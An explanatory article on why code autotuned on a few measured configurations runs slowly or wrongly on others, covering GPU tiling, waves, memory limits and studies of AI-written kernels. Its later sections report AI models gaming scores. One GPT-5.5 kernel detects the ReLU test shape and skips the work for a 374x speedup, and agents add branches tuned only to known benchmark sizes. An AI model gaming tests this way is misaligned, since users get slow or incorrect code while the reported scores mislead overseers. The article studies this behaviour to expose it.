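# Why Code Optimized on a Few Test Configurations Performs Badly on Others

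## What it means to optimize code by measurement

Optimizing code by measurement means producing many versions of a program, running each one and keeping the fastest. Programmers have long done this by hand. An *autotuner* is a program that does it automatically, and more recently AI agents built on large language models have begun to do it by rewriting the code. *Autotuning Programs with Algorithmic Choice* (Ansel, 2014) describes all program optimization as a search over the possible ways to implement a program. Measurement guides that search well because modern processors are too complicated for anyone to predict reliably which version will be fastest. But a measurement covers only the inputs and machine used in the test. The version that was fastest in the test may be slow or give wrong answers on other inputs, without any error message or drop in the score.

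### Kernels and tiles

Most of this work concerns *kernels*, small routines on which the speed of a whole program depends. Today the word usually means a routine that runs on a graphics processor (GPU). *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes such kernels as the basic components of deep learning. A typical kernel multiplies a matrix A, with M rows and K columns, by a matrix B, with K rows and N columns. M, N and K are the *shape* of the problem.

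The kernel always performs M × N × K multiplications, each followed by an addition, but its memory traffic depends on how it is written. A processor can multiply numbers much faster than it can fetch them from main memory, so it keeps recently used ones in a small, fast store called a cache. If nothing stays in the cache, a plain triple loop fetches two numbers for every multiplication, or 2MNK in total. A tiled kernel cuts the matrices into square blocks, or *tiles*, with b numbers on each side. It loads one tile of A and one of B and does every multiplication that the pair allows before moving on, so each number it fetches is used in b multiplications. Whaley, Petitet and Dongarra (2000), in *Automated Empirical Optimizations of Software and the ATLAS project*, count 2MNK/b + MN reads for this scheme, where the last term covers the result matrix. When M, N and K are all 1,024 and b is 64,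 tiling reduces the number of reads from 2.1 billion to about 35 million.

The benefit that the formula predicts for larger tiles is lost once a tile overflows the cache. On a GPU, tile size also affects register usage, shared memory and parallelism, according to PyTorch's *Helion* (2025), which introduces a language for writing GPU kernels. Larger tiles take up more of the chip's fast storage, and there are fewer of them to spread across its processors. Tile size also interacts with other choices, such as the order in which the kernel visits the tiles and how far it unrolls a loop (writes out several passes as straight-line code to reduce the overhead of looping). Programmers therefore time the alternatives. According to Whaley and colleagues, even a programmer who knows the size and properties of the cache cannot work out the best tile from them, because it depends on "a host of interlocking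 factors which defy a priori understanding".

### One autotuning run

To autotune a kernel, the programmer first lists the choices that affect its speed but not its answer, and the values each may take. A *setting* assigns one value to each choice. NVIDIA's *Autotuning*, a guide to the company's kernel language Tilus, gives an example in which the kernel may use 4, 8 or 16 warps (a warp is a group of 32 threads that execute together) and tiles of 16×16, 16×32 or 32×16. Each warp count can be combined with each tile size, which makes nine settings. The first time a program calls the kernel with an input of a given size, Tilus compiles all nine versions, runs them on the actual data and keeps the fastest.

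Real lists of settings are far longer. In *Analyzing Search Techniques for Autotuning Image-based GPU Kernels*, Tørring and Elster (2022) had six parameters to tune, with over two million possible settings. Timing them all is impractical, so tuners time only a sample. The search methods that Tørring and Elster compared were allowed only 25 to 400 timings. Many tuners use the timings they already have to guess which settings to try next, and keep track of the best one found so far, called the *incumbent*.

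In PyTorch's log of one such run, for a matrix multiplication, the tuner tried 1,520 settings in 586.6 seconds and selected tiles of 64 in each of the three dimensions and 8 warps. The developer then copies the selected setting into the source code, so that Helion skips the search and compiles only that kernel. A user who later multiplies a tall, thin matrix gets the same 64×64×64 tiles, even if the tuner timed a different shape.

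A little notation makes the gap plain. Write t(s, c) for the running time of setting s on case c. The case, or *evaluation configuration*, includes everything about a measurement other than the code: the problem size, the input data, any parameters and the hardware. The tuner picks a case c₀ and looks for the setting s* that makes t(s*, c₀) as small as possible. Users then experience t(s*, c) for whatever c they bring. Two ratios describe how well they fare:

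- *Speedup* is the old running time divided by the new one. Below 1, the new version is slower.
- *Slowdown over oracle* is t(s*, c) divided by the time of the best known setting for the same c. A value of 1.0 is optimal.

A perfect search achieves a slowdown of 1.0 on c₀. It puts no limit on the slowdown anywhere else.

The literature uses the word "configuration" for both s and c. The configurations of Tørring and Elster are settings, and so are the "configs" in the documentation of Triton, another language for GPU kernels. Triton handles the cases through a separate parameter, "key", which lists arguments such as an input's size. When one of these arguments changes, Triton times all the settings again. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026), a study of AI-written kernels, uses "configurations" for the cases. *JustGoal* (2026), which also concerns AI-written kernels, uses the word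 for a way of running the agents, such as giving each session a single shape to optimize. A report of tests on "ten configurations" may thus describe ten versions of a kernel on one input or one version on ten inputs, and only the second is evidence about how the kernel will perform on an eleventh input.

### Two early libraries that tuned themselves

Autotuning is older than GPU computing. FFTW, whose first version dates from 1997, computes the discrete Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into its frequencies. Whaley and colleagues believed it was the first successful autotuning library. Frigo and Johnson explain in *The Design and Implementation of FFTW3* that the user first gives the library's planner the array sizes and memory layout of a problem, but not the data. The planner times many ways of splitting the transform into smaller ones and returns the fastest as a plan, which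 the user can run any number of times. Planning is slow, but programs that need speed usually perform many transforms of the same size, so the time saved makes up for it. FFTW therefore takes its measurements on the user's own machine, for the one size and layout that the user will run.

ATLAS, a linear algebra library, tunes itself once, when it is installed. It first tests the machine to find the size of the cache closest to the processor, the kind of multiply and add instructions that work best, and the approximate number of usable registers. Then it times different tile sizes and loop unrollings for matrix multiplication. In 2000, this took one to two hours for each numerical precision.

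ATLAS tunes for the machine, including the compiler. When an early version of gcc could use only 16 of the 32 floating-point registers on Sun's UltraSparc processor, the best setting used about 16. Once a later version could use the others, ATLAS found a new best setting that used more. Users can supply matrices of any shape, which ATLAS partly accounts for with two routines. One first copies the matrices into a tile-friendly layout, and the other works on them in place, since copying small matrices can take longer than multiplying them. During installation, ATLAS times both routines on matrices of various shapes to find where copying starts to save time, and it chooses between them at each call. Shipping several versions of a routine with a rule that picks one for each input is called *multi-versioning*.

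### How an AI agent's search differs

An AI agent's loop looks much like an autotuner's. In Gallego's experiments a language model receives a description of the task, the incumbent kernel and the results of the previous attempt, and writes a new kernel. A test harness compiles it, runs it on a few evaluation configurations, checks the answers and computes a score. For n configurations the score is

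S = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n) × (χ₁ × χ₂ × … × χₙ),

where fᵢ is the kernel's speed on configuration i as a fraction of the most that the hardware could sustain, and χᵢ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The score is thus a geometric mean of speeds, and one wrong answer reduces it to zero. If the new kernel scores strictly higher than the incumbent, it takes the incumbent's place; otherwise the harness discards it. After the last round Gallego also measures the final kernel on a *held-out configuration*, a case that played no part in the search.

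An autotuner chooses from a list written beforehand, while an agent can submit any program that compiles. *KernelArc* (2026) describes a system of several cooperating agents whose results would not all fit in any fixed list of settings. They include a matrix multiplication with hand-placed low-level instructions, fixed tables of settings for NVIDIA's own library, operations fused into a single kernel, and code paths that run only for certain shapes.

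Using a language model to choose settings from a fixed list is still autotuning. In PyTorch's *From Minutes to Seconds*, a model proposes settings for Helion kernels from the usual fixed space and does not change the kernels' source code. It needed to try about 55 settings per kernel, compared with about 546 for the standard search, and the resulting kernels were on average within 1% of the same speed.

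Every setting on a well-made list computes the same function, so a bad choice only makes the code slower, but a rewritten kernel may compute something different. Zhang and colleagues found an extreme case in a kernel that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The standard test used only numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The kernel checked whether the input had the shape used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. It passed the test with a reported speedup of 374 times. This is an example of *fingerprinting*, in which code detects a measured case and behaves differently.

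### Specialization, brittleness and silent regression

*Specialization* means making code fast for particular cases, and it is often desirable. Another GPT-5.5 kernel from Zhang and colleagues runs a chain of operations over the 64 channels of a neural-network layer. Its loop hard-codes the number 64, so the compiler can unroll the loop completely and keep the intermediate values in registers, and the kernel runs 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. Given more than 64 channels, it would ignore the extra ones and return a wrong result. Two language models audited the code, and both labelled it a cheat. Zhang and colleagues overruled them, arguing that fixing dimensions in advance is how GPU kernels become fast. The auditors read the code correctly, but its limit does harm only if someone runs the kernel on a wider layer.

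Specialization is right when the deployed cases are known and few. A company that serves one model on one type of GPU can tune for that model's shapes and ignore the rest. It should count those shapes first, because there may be many. The benchmark in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026), drawn from records of a production cluster, has 440 shapes for 30 operators, or about 15 per operator.

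Code is *brittle* when its speed depends on conditions that may change without anyone revisiting the code. Ansel's example is the stable sort in the C++ standard library that came with the gcc compiler. It splits a list into smaller and smaller pieces and switches to a simpler method, insertion sort, for pieces of fewer than 15 elements. That cutoff dates back to at least 2001 and suited the machines of the time, but Ansel found that cutoffs of around 60 to 150 did much better on the machines of 2014. The sort still gave correct answers. Choosing a new fixed cutoff would not have solved the problem permanently, because the best cutoff also depends on the size of the elements and how long they take to compare. Tilus avoids one form of this problem by storing each winning setting with the name of the GPU and the versions of the software, and tuning again if any of them differs.

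A *silent regression* is a loss of speed or correctness on unmeasured cases that raises no error and lowers no reported score. One of Gallego's tasks was to optimize a multiplication routine from cryptography that runs in two modes, but the search measured only one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote a subroutine that both modes share. In the measured mode, the routine became 2.10 times as fast as the original. A held-out measurement showed that in the other mode it ran at 0.34 times its original speed, taking about three times as long, although its answers were still correct. The second mode never appears in the model's recorded reasoning over ten rounds.

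Code optimized on a few configurations can run slowly on others for three reasons. First, the best choice differs between cases because the part of the hardware that limits speed depends on the input shape and the processor. Second, every timing contains some noise, so the fastest of a thousand timings is probably one that noise made look faster. Third, the score includes only the measured cases, so a rewrite that gains 1% on those and halves the speed of all the others still replaces the current version.

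## Why the fastest setting changes with problem size and hardware

A GPU has a fixed number of processors, a fixed amount of fast memory beside each one, and a fixed rate at which it can fetch data from main memory. A setting is fast when the work it creates suits these limits. The work also depends on the size of the matrices, and the limits differ between GPUs, so a setting that is fast for one matrix size or GPU can be slow for another.

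### Partly filled rounds

A matrix multiplication kernel gives each tile of the output to one of the GPU's processors. If there are more tiles than processors, the processors work in rounds, which engineers call waves. Every tile takes about the same time, so a last round with only a few tiles lasts nearly as long as a full one, while most of the processors sit idle. *From Roofline to Ruggedness* (2026) gives the fraction of the processors' slots that hold work as

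η = W / (⌈W/C⌉ × C), where W = ⌈M/T⌉ × ⌈N/T⌉.

Here T is the side of a square tile, W is the number of tiles, C is the number of processors, and the brackets mean rounding up. On a GPU with 20 processors, 21 tiles take two rounds and fill 21 of the 40 slots, or 53%.

This effect alone can make a large tile faster at one size and a small tile faster at another. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) profiles the NVIDIA H100, a GPU with 132 processors. Suppose each processor handles one tile at a time. A 4096×4096 output divides into 1,024 tiles of 128×128, which take 8 rounds, or 4,096 tiles of 64×64, which take 32 rounds. Both fill 97% of the slots, so the large tile is faster, because it uses each loaded number in twice as many calculations.

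Suppose the small tile runs at 0.8 of the large tile's efficiency. It contains a quarter of the work, so it takes 1/(4 × 0.8) = 0.3125 times as long. If one large tile takes one unit of time, the whole multiplication takes 8 units with large tiles and 32 × 0.3125 = 10 units with small ones.

At 1536×1536 there are 144 large tiles. They need two rounds, with 132 tiles in the first and 12 in the second, so they fill 55% of the slots and take 2 units of time. The 576 small tiles need five rounds, fill 87% of the slots and take 1.56 units, so the small tile is now faster. A programmer who tuned only at 4096 would choose the large tile and have a slowdown over oracle of 1.28 at 1536, while tuning only at 1536 would lead to the small tile and a slowdown of 1.25 at 4096.

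The same arithmetic gives these results for other sizes:

| Output | Large tiles | Rounds | Time | Small tiles | Rounds | Time | Faster tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024×1024 | 64 | 1 | 1.00 | 256 | 2 | 0.63 | small, by 60% |
| 1408×1408 | 121 | 1 | 1.00 | 484 | 4 | 1.25 | large, by 25% |
| 1536×1536 | 144 | 2 | 2.00 | 576 | 5 | 1.56 | small, by 28% |
| 2048×2048 | 256 | 2 | 2.00 | 1,024 | 8 | 2.50 | large, by 25% |
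| 4096×4096 | 1,024 | 8 | 8.00 | 4,096 | 32 | 10.00 | large, by 25% |

There is no size above which the large tile is always faster. It is faster at 1408 and 2048 but slower at 1536, and someone who tested only 1408 and 2048 would have no reason to suspect the exception.

The number of processors also affects which tile size is faster. On a GPU with 152 processors, all 144 large tiles of the 1536×1536 case fit into one round, and the large tile is 25% faster. On NVIDIA's A100, which has 108, the small tile is faster, but only by 7%. These figures assume that the small tile's efficiency is always 0.8 and that each processor works on one tile at a time. On real hardware, the efficiency varies, and a processor can often work on several small tiles at once.

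NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background* (2023) reports a test on an A100 that shows the jump from one round to two. The test used tiles of 256×128 and an output of 2,304 rows. With 1,536 columns, there are exactly 108 tiles, one per processor. Adding 8 columns, or 0.5%, creates 9 more tiles, which need a second round and roughly double the running time. NVIDIA fixed the tile size for this test, but its cuBLAS library normally estimates which of several tile sizes will be fastest for each call.

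The loss shrinks as the multiplication grows, because larger multiplications take more rounds. A kernel that completes r full rounds before the last one wastes less than 1/(r + 1) of the slots, so the waste can approach half after one full round but stays below a tenth after ten.

A different kernel design can also reduce the loss. Many recent kernels are *persistent*. *WaveTune* (2026) explains that these kernels start only about as many blocks of threads as the GPU has processors. Each block then works through several tiles, but the tiles may still not divide evenly among the blocks. *cuDNN Linear Attention* (2026) gives the case of 160 tiles on 152 processors, where a persistent kernel takes two full rounds for 1.05 rounds of work. It describes cutting the leftover tiles into segments that the idle processors can share. In the 1536×1536 example, cutting each of the 12 leftover large tiles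 into 11 segments would give one segment to each of the 132 processors. The time would ideally fall from 2 units to about 1.09, making the large tile the faster one again. In practice, the kernel also needs time to add up the partial results.

### Fast memory and registers

The data for a tile has to fit in the fast memory beside the processor, which limits how large the tile can be. *The Art of Closed-Formula Defaults* (2026) works out the limit for an AMD GPU with 64 KB of fast local memory per processor. The kernel loads a slice of A and a slice of B together, so the tile must satisfy

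(rows + columns) × slice depth × bytes per number ≤ 64 KB.

A 128×128 tile with slices 32 deep and 4-byte numbers needs 256 × 32 × 4 bytes, or 32 KB. A 256×256 tile with the same depth needs all 64 KB.

The running totals for the output usually stay in registers until the tile is complete. A 128×128 tile has 16,384 totals. Each H100 processor has 65,536 registers, according to Siavashi and colleagues, so the totals take up a quarter of them. A 256×256 tile would take up every register and leave none for the rest of the calculation.

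Even a tile that fits may leave too little room for other work. When one warp is waiting for data, the processor can switch to another, so it helps to have many warps loaded at once. An H100 processor can hold 64 warps, but most of the kernels that Siavashi and colleagues profiled used so many registers and so much local memory that only 8 to 12 fit. In the matrix multiplications, both resources limited the number of warps, so saving only registers would not have made room for more.

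These limits differ widely between GPUs. A setting that needs 100 KB of local memory can run on an H100, which can give a kernel up to 228 KB, but not on the AMD GPU with 64 KB.

The processors also share a larger cache behind their local memory, which holds 60 MB on the H100. Two 4096×4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers need 67 MB and overflow it, while two 1536×1536 matrices need less than 10 MB. At the smaller size, the processors can get most of their repeated reads from the cache, so the large tile's better reuse saves less time. This is one reason the factor of 0.8 in the tile example would not stay constant. Engineers account for such interactions when they build automatic kernel selectors. *Hardware-Aware Features for CUTLASS Kernel Selection* (2026) lists how full the last round is, the waste at the matrix edges and the size of the data relative to the cache among the inputs for choosing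 a kernel from an NVIDIA library.

### Compute-bound and memory-bound shapes

A kernel is *compute-bound* if arithmetic takes up most of its time and *memory-bound* if it mostly waits for data. A simple way to predict which it will be is to divide the number of arithmetic operations by the number of bytes the kernel must move:

intensity = 2MNK / (bytes in A, B and the output).

A kernel is compute-bound if its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs per byte moved, exceeds the number of operations the GPU can perform in the time it takes to move one byte. For 16-bit numbers on NVIDIA's V100, that threshold is 138.9. NVIDIA calculates an intensity of 2,730 for the product of two 8192×8192 matrices, so that kernel is compute-bound. If the second matrix has only 128 columns, the intensity falls to 124.1 and the kernel becomes memory-bound.

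The threshold also depends on the GPU. It is about 214 on the H100 that Siavashi and colleagues used, higher than on the V100, because arithmetic has become faster relative to memory. Multiplying two n×n matrices of 16-bit numbers has an intensity of n/3, or about 171 when n is 512, so this multiplication is compute-bound on the V100 and memory-bound on the H100 by this estimate. NVIDIA calls the method a simplified rule of thumb because it ignores the caches.

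Large language models regularly cross the threshold within a single conversation. When a model processes a prompt, each layer multiplies its weights by a matrix with one row per token (a word or piece of a word). The model then generates its answer one token at a time, so the matrix has only one row per user being served. With 4096×4096 weights, processing a 2,048-token prompt has an intensity of 1,024, while generating text for eight users at once has an intensity of about 8.

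Siavashi and colleagues measured the effect on one layer of a model, keeping the text length and the number of users the same. When the model read the whole prompt, the layer kept the processors' arithmetic and other units about 97% busy. When the serving software had already stored the results for nearly all of the prompt, only a few rows were left to process, and the units were about 9% busy. NVIDIA's library chose a large tile in the first case and smaller ones in the second. With so few rows, the kernel uses each weight only a few times whatever the tile size, and speed depends on keeping enough memory requests in progress. An engineer who tunes this layer only on long prompts is optimizing for how fast the processors' units can work, which hardly matters while the model writes.

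### Remainders and alignment

Most matrices do not divide exactly into tiles. Four tiles of 128×128 cover a 256×256 output, but a single extra column requires two more. Each tile does the full amount of arithmetic even if it is almost empty, so NVIDIA points out that the kernel performs 1.5 times as many operations for 0.39% more useful work. With 64×64 tiles, the extra column would raise the number of tiles from 16 to 20, only 1.25 times as many. A small tile can therefore be faster at such a size, even if it would be slower at a size that divides evenly.

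Some of this waste is built into the processor. The H100's matrix instruction for 16-bit numbers always works on 64 rows. When a model generates text for one to eight users, only 1.6% to 12.5% of those rows contain real data. Siavashi and colleagues stress that no choice of tile can fix this, and that the remedy is processing more rows together. Even a long autotuning search would therefore improve speed little here.

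Sizes also affect how data lines up in memory. For 16-bit numbers, NVIDIA recommends dimensions that are multiples of 8, or of 64 on the A100. Before version 11.0, NVIDIA's cuBLAS library could use the GPU's Tensor Cores, which multiply small blocks of matrices, only when the dimensions were multiples of 8. Version 11.0 removed that restriction, which made multiplications with other values of K (the dimension the two matrices share) two to four times as fast. Among those values, even numbers still ran faster than odd ones. Test sizes that are all large powers of two meet every one of these conditions, so they don't measure how code performs on a matrix with 4,097 columns.

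One way to handle remainders is to pad the matrices with extra entries until they divide evenly. The main kernel in *CLBlast* (Nugteren, 2017), a linear algebra library for many makes of GPU, works this way. As in ATLAS, the extra copying is worthwhile only for large matrices, because copying grows with n² and multiplication with n³. CLBlast therefore has a second kernel that multiplies small matrices without padding them.

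### How much a tuned setting loses elsewhere

Using a setting tuned for another problem size sometimes slows code only slightly. *CodeGEMM* (2025) introduces a kernel that multiplies compressed model weights by a vector. With 4096×4096 weights, a tile width of 32 took 26.57 microseconds and a width of 64 took 26.76. With 8192×8192 weights, a width of 32 took 39.04 microseconds and a width of 64 took 37.23. The best width changed with the size, but the other took less than 5% longer in both cases.

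CLBlast is a much worse case. To save time, its tuner optimizes each kernel for one fixed problem size unless the user asks for another. In *A Few Fit Most*, Hochgraf and Pai (2025) tested how well the library's matrix multiplication settings work at other sizes. They timed up to 1,775 settings on five GPUs from four manufacturers, using up to 64 shapes with M, N and K each set to 256, 512, 1,024 or 4,096. For ARM's Mali-G71, a phone GPU, CLBlast had tuned the default setting for multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices. That setting reached less than 15% of the best speed on four shapes, a slowdown over oracle of more than 6.7. One of the four differed from the tuned size in only one dimension, which was 4,096 instead of 1,024.

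The loss on those shapes may be greater than 85%, because Hochgraf and Pai could time only a fraction of the possible settings and compared the default with the best one they found. These are extreme cases, though, and on all five GPUs a small group of kernels chosen together came close to the best speed.

The fastest setting also changes from one GPU to another. Tørring, van Werkhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Benchmarking Suite for Kernel Tuners*, introduced a set of seven tunable kernels called BAT 2.0 and ran it on four NVIDIA GPUs. For four of the kernels, they timed every valid setting, so they knew which was fastest on each GPU. When they ran each GPU's fastest setting on the other three, it reached between 58.5% and 99.9% of the best speed on the new GPU.

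The worst result came from a kernel that finds which points lie inside a polygon. The best setting for the RTX 3090 reached only 58.5% of the best speed on the RTX Titan and 67.1% on the RTX 2080 Ti, both from an older generation. Settings for this kernel transferred very well between the RTX 3090 and the RTX 3060, which belong to the same generation. For most kernels in the suite, the best setting was 1.5 to 3.06 times as fast as the median one. Reaching 58.5% of the best speed is a 1.71-fold slowdown, so moving to an older GPU can cancel much of the gain from tuning. The same parameters mattered most on all four GPUs, but their best values differed.

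The losses can be much greater between GPUs from different manufacturers. In *GPU Performance Portability Needs Autotuning*, Ringlein, Parnell and Stoica (2025) wrote one Triton kernel for flash attention, a method that computes a language model's attention step tile by tile to reduce memory traffic. They tuned the kernel separately for NVIDIA's A100 and AMD's MI250, for up to 24 hours on each. They took prompt lengths and batch sizes from real use and the dimensions of the attention step from Llama 3 8B. When they swapped the best settings between the two GPUs, speed fell by at least 20%. In the worst case, a setting tuned for the MI250 reached only 7% of the best speed on the A100. Some settings did not run on the other GPU.

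The kernel's source code was the same on both GPUs, and with the right settings it was broadly competitive with a library hand-optimized for each one, so the losses came from the settings. An AI agent that rewrites code for one GPU can build such choices into the code, leaving no list of settings to choose from for another GPU.

### Grid shape at equal size

Problems of the same total size can differ in shape, so total size alone is not enough to describe a case. In *Autotuning GPU Thread Block Sizes for Large-Scale Stencil Applications*, Nava Garcia and Reguly (2026) studied stencil programs, which simulate things like fluids and seismic waves by repeatedly updating every cell of a grid from its neighbors. They ran eight programs with 459 kernels on five GPUs. For most programs, they used grids of about 8, 27 and 64 million cells and tested ten shapes at each size. The tuner chose how many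 threads a block had in each direction, and they timed every case five times.

In selected comparisons of grids with equal numbers of cells, the slower shape took 0.8% to 34.6% longer. The largest difference was in a combustion program on AMD's MI300A, where a cube of 256×256×256 cells took 141 seconds and a slab of 1024×512×32 cells took 190. The slab also took 30% longer on the H100 and 19% longer on the A100.

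The tuner chose settings for each shape separately, so the slab is harder for this program even with settings tuned for it. The study does not establish why, but a slab of those dimensions has 2.9 times the surface area of the cube, so extra work at the boundaries may be part of the reason. Anyone judging a speedup therefore needs to know the shape of the grid as well as its size of 17 million cells.

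The benefit of tuning also depended on grid shape. On the MI300A, a seismic program with 27 million cells ran 1.93 times as fast with the tuned settings as with the default on one shape, and 0.87 times as fast on another. The tuner had also tried the default, so the tuned program could not have been slower if the tuner had always picked the fastest candidate. But it tried each candidate only once per kernel, so noise in the timings may have led it to pick slower ones.

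### Settings that carry over

Other experiments found settings that work well on nearly everything. In *Deconstructing iterative optimization* (2012), Chen, Fang and colleagues tested whether one set of compiler options, which switch individual optimizations on or off, can suit many inputs. They used 1,000 data sets for 32 programs and two compilers, GCC and Intel's ICC. For every program, they found at least one combination of options that achieved 83% or more of the best possible speedup across all the data sets, which is a slowdown over oracle of about 1.2 at most. Averaged over a program's data sets, these combinations were up to 3.75 times as fast as the compiler's highest standard optimization level.

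This is strong evidence that input data need not make tuning fragile. It does not show that tuning on one data set is safe, because Chen and colleagues found the good combinations by looking at all the data sets. The best combination also differed for each program. An earlier, smaller study by Fursin, Cavazos and colleagues (2007), with 20 data sets per program, reached a similar but more cautious conclusion. Most programs performed consistently across data sets, but the variation could grow considerably when the compiler applied many optimizations.

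Some individual programs are exceptions. *A Collective Knowledge workflow for collaborative research into multi-objective autotuning* (2018) reports a test of a JPEG decoder on 20 images, run on a Raspberry Pi 3, a small low-cost computer. The most efficient combination of compiler options that volunteers had found made the decoder 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast on five images, but the standard optimization level was better on the other fifteen. Tuning on one of the first five images would have made the decoder slower on most of the others. According to the paper, it is often very hard to find a property of the data that predicts which group an input belongs to.

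Compiler options probably carry over better than tile sizes because they depend less on the data and the hardware. Chen and colleagues found that a handful of optimizations produced most of the speedup. An option that removes unnecessary instructions from a loop helps with almost any data that passes through the loop. But a tile size has to match the dimensions of the matrix, the number of processors and the amount of fast memory, so a change in any of these may make it a poor fit.

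The choice of setting has little effect on the speed of some kernels. CLBlast's AXPY routine, for example, multiplies one vector by a number and adds the result to another. It uses each element only once, so tiling cannot improve reuse, and its speed depends almost entirely on memory. Nugteren found that the number of threads in a group and the amount of work per thread made little difference on most GPUs, as long as neither was extreme. The choice of setting affects matrix multiplication far more.

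How much the choice of setting matters also depends on the hardware. In Hochgraf and Pai's measurements on an NVIDIA Quadro, the middle half of all settings took 1.8 to 4.3 times as long as the best one. On the Mali, the range was 2.6 to 13.2. Tuning barely sped up the seismic program that Nava Garcia and Reguly tested on an H100, where speedups at 27 million cells ranged from 0.999 to 1.010 across grid shapes. On the older V100, the same program at the same size ran 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast after tuning. A developer who had only an H100 might conclude that the program did not need tuning and leave V100 users with a default that takes nearly twice as long as necessary.

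## How AI agents specialize GPU code to the cases they are scored on

An AI agent rewrites the source code itself, so it can give one input size a fast path and leave the others on a slow one, or write code that returns wrong answers for inputs the test doesn't include. Gallego measured how often agents do this without being asked, and examined the resulting kernels to find the causes.

### An experiment with 22 tasks and three models

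The tasks are kernels in Metal, Apple's language for GPU programs. Ten come from *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026) and involve scientific computing, including simulations of heat, waves and particles. The other twelve come from cryptography, where every bit of the answer has to be right. Models are trained on far less code in Metal than in CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU language, so they can rely less on remembered solutions. Each task has a working kernel to start from (the seed), three measured configurations and one held-out configuration, which differs from the others in its size, a parameter or mode, or the distribution of its data.

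Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 tried to improve the seeds in the keep-the-better loop described earlier. Most runs lasted 10 to 15 rounds. No prompt encouraged the models to exploit the test, and the cryptography tasks explicitly required code that reads its parameters at run time.

Of the 65 completed runs, 53 produced a kernel at least 1.05 times as fast as the seed on the measured configurations. Gallego calls these wins, and says that a win transfers if the kernel is also correct and at least 1.05 times as fast as the seed on the held-out configuration. Of the 53 wins, 37 transferred and 16 (30%) did not. The failures came from all three models, with six each from Opus and GPT-5.5 and four from Gemini.

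The 30% covers outcomes of very different severity. Two of the 16 kernels gave wrong answers, and four ran at about the speed of the seed. The other ten were slower than the seed, but eight of them by only 3% to 12%. The remaining two ran at 0.34 and 0.23 times its speed. The causes also differed:

| Cause | Failed wins | Example | Measured speedup | Held-out speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One case tuned, another neglected | 9 | Opus, sumcheck | 8.14 | 0.90 |
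| Wrong code on a path that never ran | 2 | Gemini, table lookup | 36.5 | wrong answer |
| Strategy fitted to the measured data or sizes | 3 | Gemini, bucket sums | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| Hardware limit, no fault in the code | 2 | Opus, wave simulation | 1.26 | 1.00 |
| Branch written for a disclosed test | 0 (4 passed) | GPT-5.5, Kyber | 3.92 | 4.08 |

### A tuned branch beside a neglected one

The clearest example comes from sumcheck, a protocol for proving that someone has computed a large sum correctly. The kernel multiplies the values of d polynomials, and d was 2 in every measured configuration. In the fourth round, Opus added a branch that runs only when d equals 2, which it called "the benchmark case" in its notes on the change. The branch does three multiplications for each pair of table entries and has no loop. All other values of d go to a general loop, whose speed did not affect the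 score. The held-out configuration used d = 3 and a different number system, and the kernel ran it at 0.90 times the speed of the seed.

The task description forbade hardcoding such values. The kernel met this rule because it reads d from its input and compares it with 2.

Gallego later ran Opus on this task again. The new winner treated all values of d alike instead of having a branch for d = 2, but its held-out speedup was 0.89, almost the same as before. This time Opus had rewritten the multiplication for the number system in the measured configurations and left the other system's multiplication unchanged from the seed. In both runs, Opus focused on changes that could improve the score.

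The largest slowdown in the experiment came from a three-dimensional Fourier transform. GPT-5.5 wrote separate routines for cubes with sides of 32, 64 and 128, the three measured sizes, and together they made the transform 2.95 times as fast. They share a table of constants that covers lengths only up to 128. For any other length N, the kernel computes the transform directly from its definition, which takes about N steps for each output value. The seed uses a fast Fourier transform, which takes about log₂N. The held-out cube has a side of 256, so the kernel needs 256 steps where the seed needs 8, or 32 times as much arithmetic. It ran at 0.23 times the speed of the seed. This slowdown, a little over fourfold, is probably smaller than 32-fold because the seed spends much of its time moving data.

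Two more of GPT-5.5's winning kernels, for a model of magnetism and a fluid simulation, have special code paths for grid widths that are powers of two. GPT-5.5 justified one of these paths by writing that "the benchmark sizes are already known". The held-out widths, 1,536 and 192, matched none of them. At those widths, the magnetism kernel's speed fell from 1.09 times the seed's to 0.88 times, and the fluid kernel's fell from 1.33 times to 1.01.

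### A slowdown without a branch

In the cryptographic multiplication that fell to 0.34 times its original speed, Opus rewrote the subroutine that both modes share so that it processes four bits at a time, using a table of 16 precomputed values for each thread. The code has no branch that favors the measured mode.

The compiler inserts a copy of the subroutine wherever the kernel uses it. The measured mode needs 3 copies per thread, but the held-out mode needs 15. With 15 copies, the values each thread must keep no longer fit in its registers, so the compiler moves some to slower memory, and the thread spends much of its time fetching them back.

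A reviewer who searched the code for checks on specific parameter values would find nothing wrong. Rewriting the shared subroutine was not itself a mistake. Gemini and GPT-5.5 also rewrote it, using methods that need fewer registers, and their kernels were 4.13 and 4.49 times as fast as the seed in the held-out mode. The failure depended on which idea the model happened to try. When Gallego repeated the Opus run, all ten new kernels were correct but slower than the seed, so there was no speedup to test.

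### Wrong answers in code that never ran

A neglected branch can also be wrong. One cryptography task involves table lookups and arithmetic modulo a large prime. Every measured configuration used the same prime, and the held-out configuration used a different one. Gemini wrote code for both primes.

For the second prime, p, Gemini's kernel used Barrett reduction, which finds a remainder without a slow division. The method multiplies the number by a constant, 2⁶⁴/p rounded down, and drops the last 64 bits of the product to estimate the quotient. Subtracting the quotient times p leaves the remainder. Gemini's constant was off by 5 from the correct value, 9,162,596,893. An error of that size sometimes makes the quotient off by one, which can make the remainder wrong. The measured configurations never ran this code, so the kernel won with a speedup of 36.5. GPT-5.5 used the right constant on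 the same task, and its kernel was 46.0 times as fast as the seed on the measured configurations and 27.2 times as fast on the held-out one.

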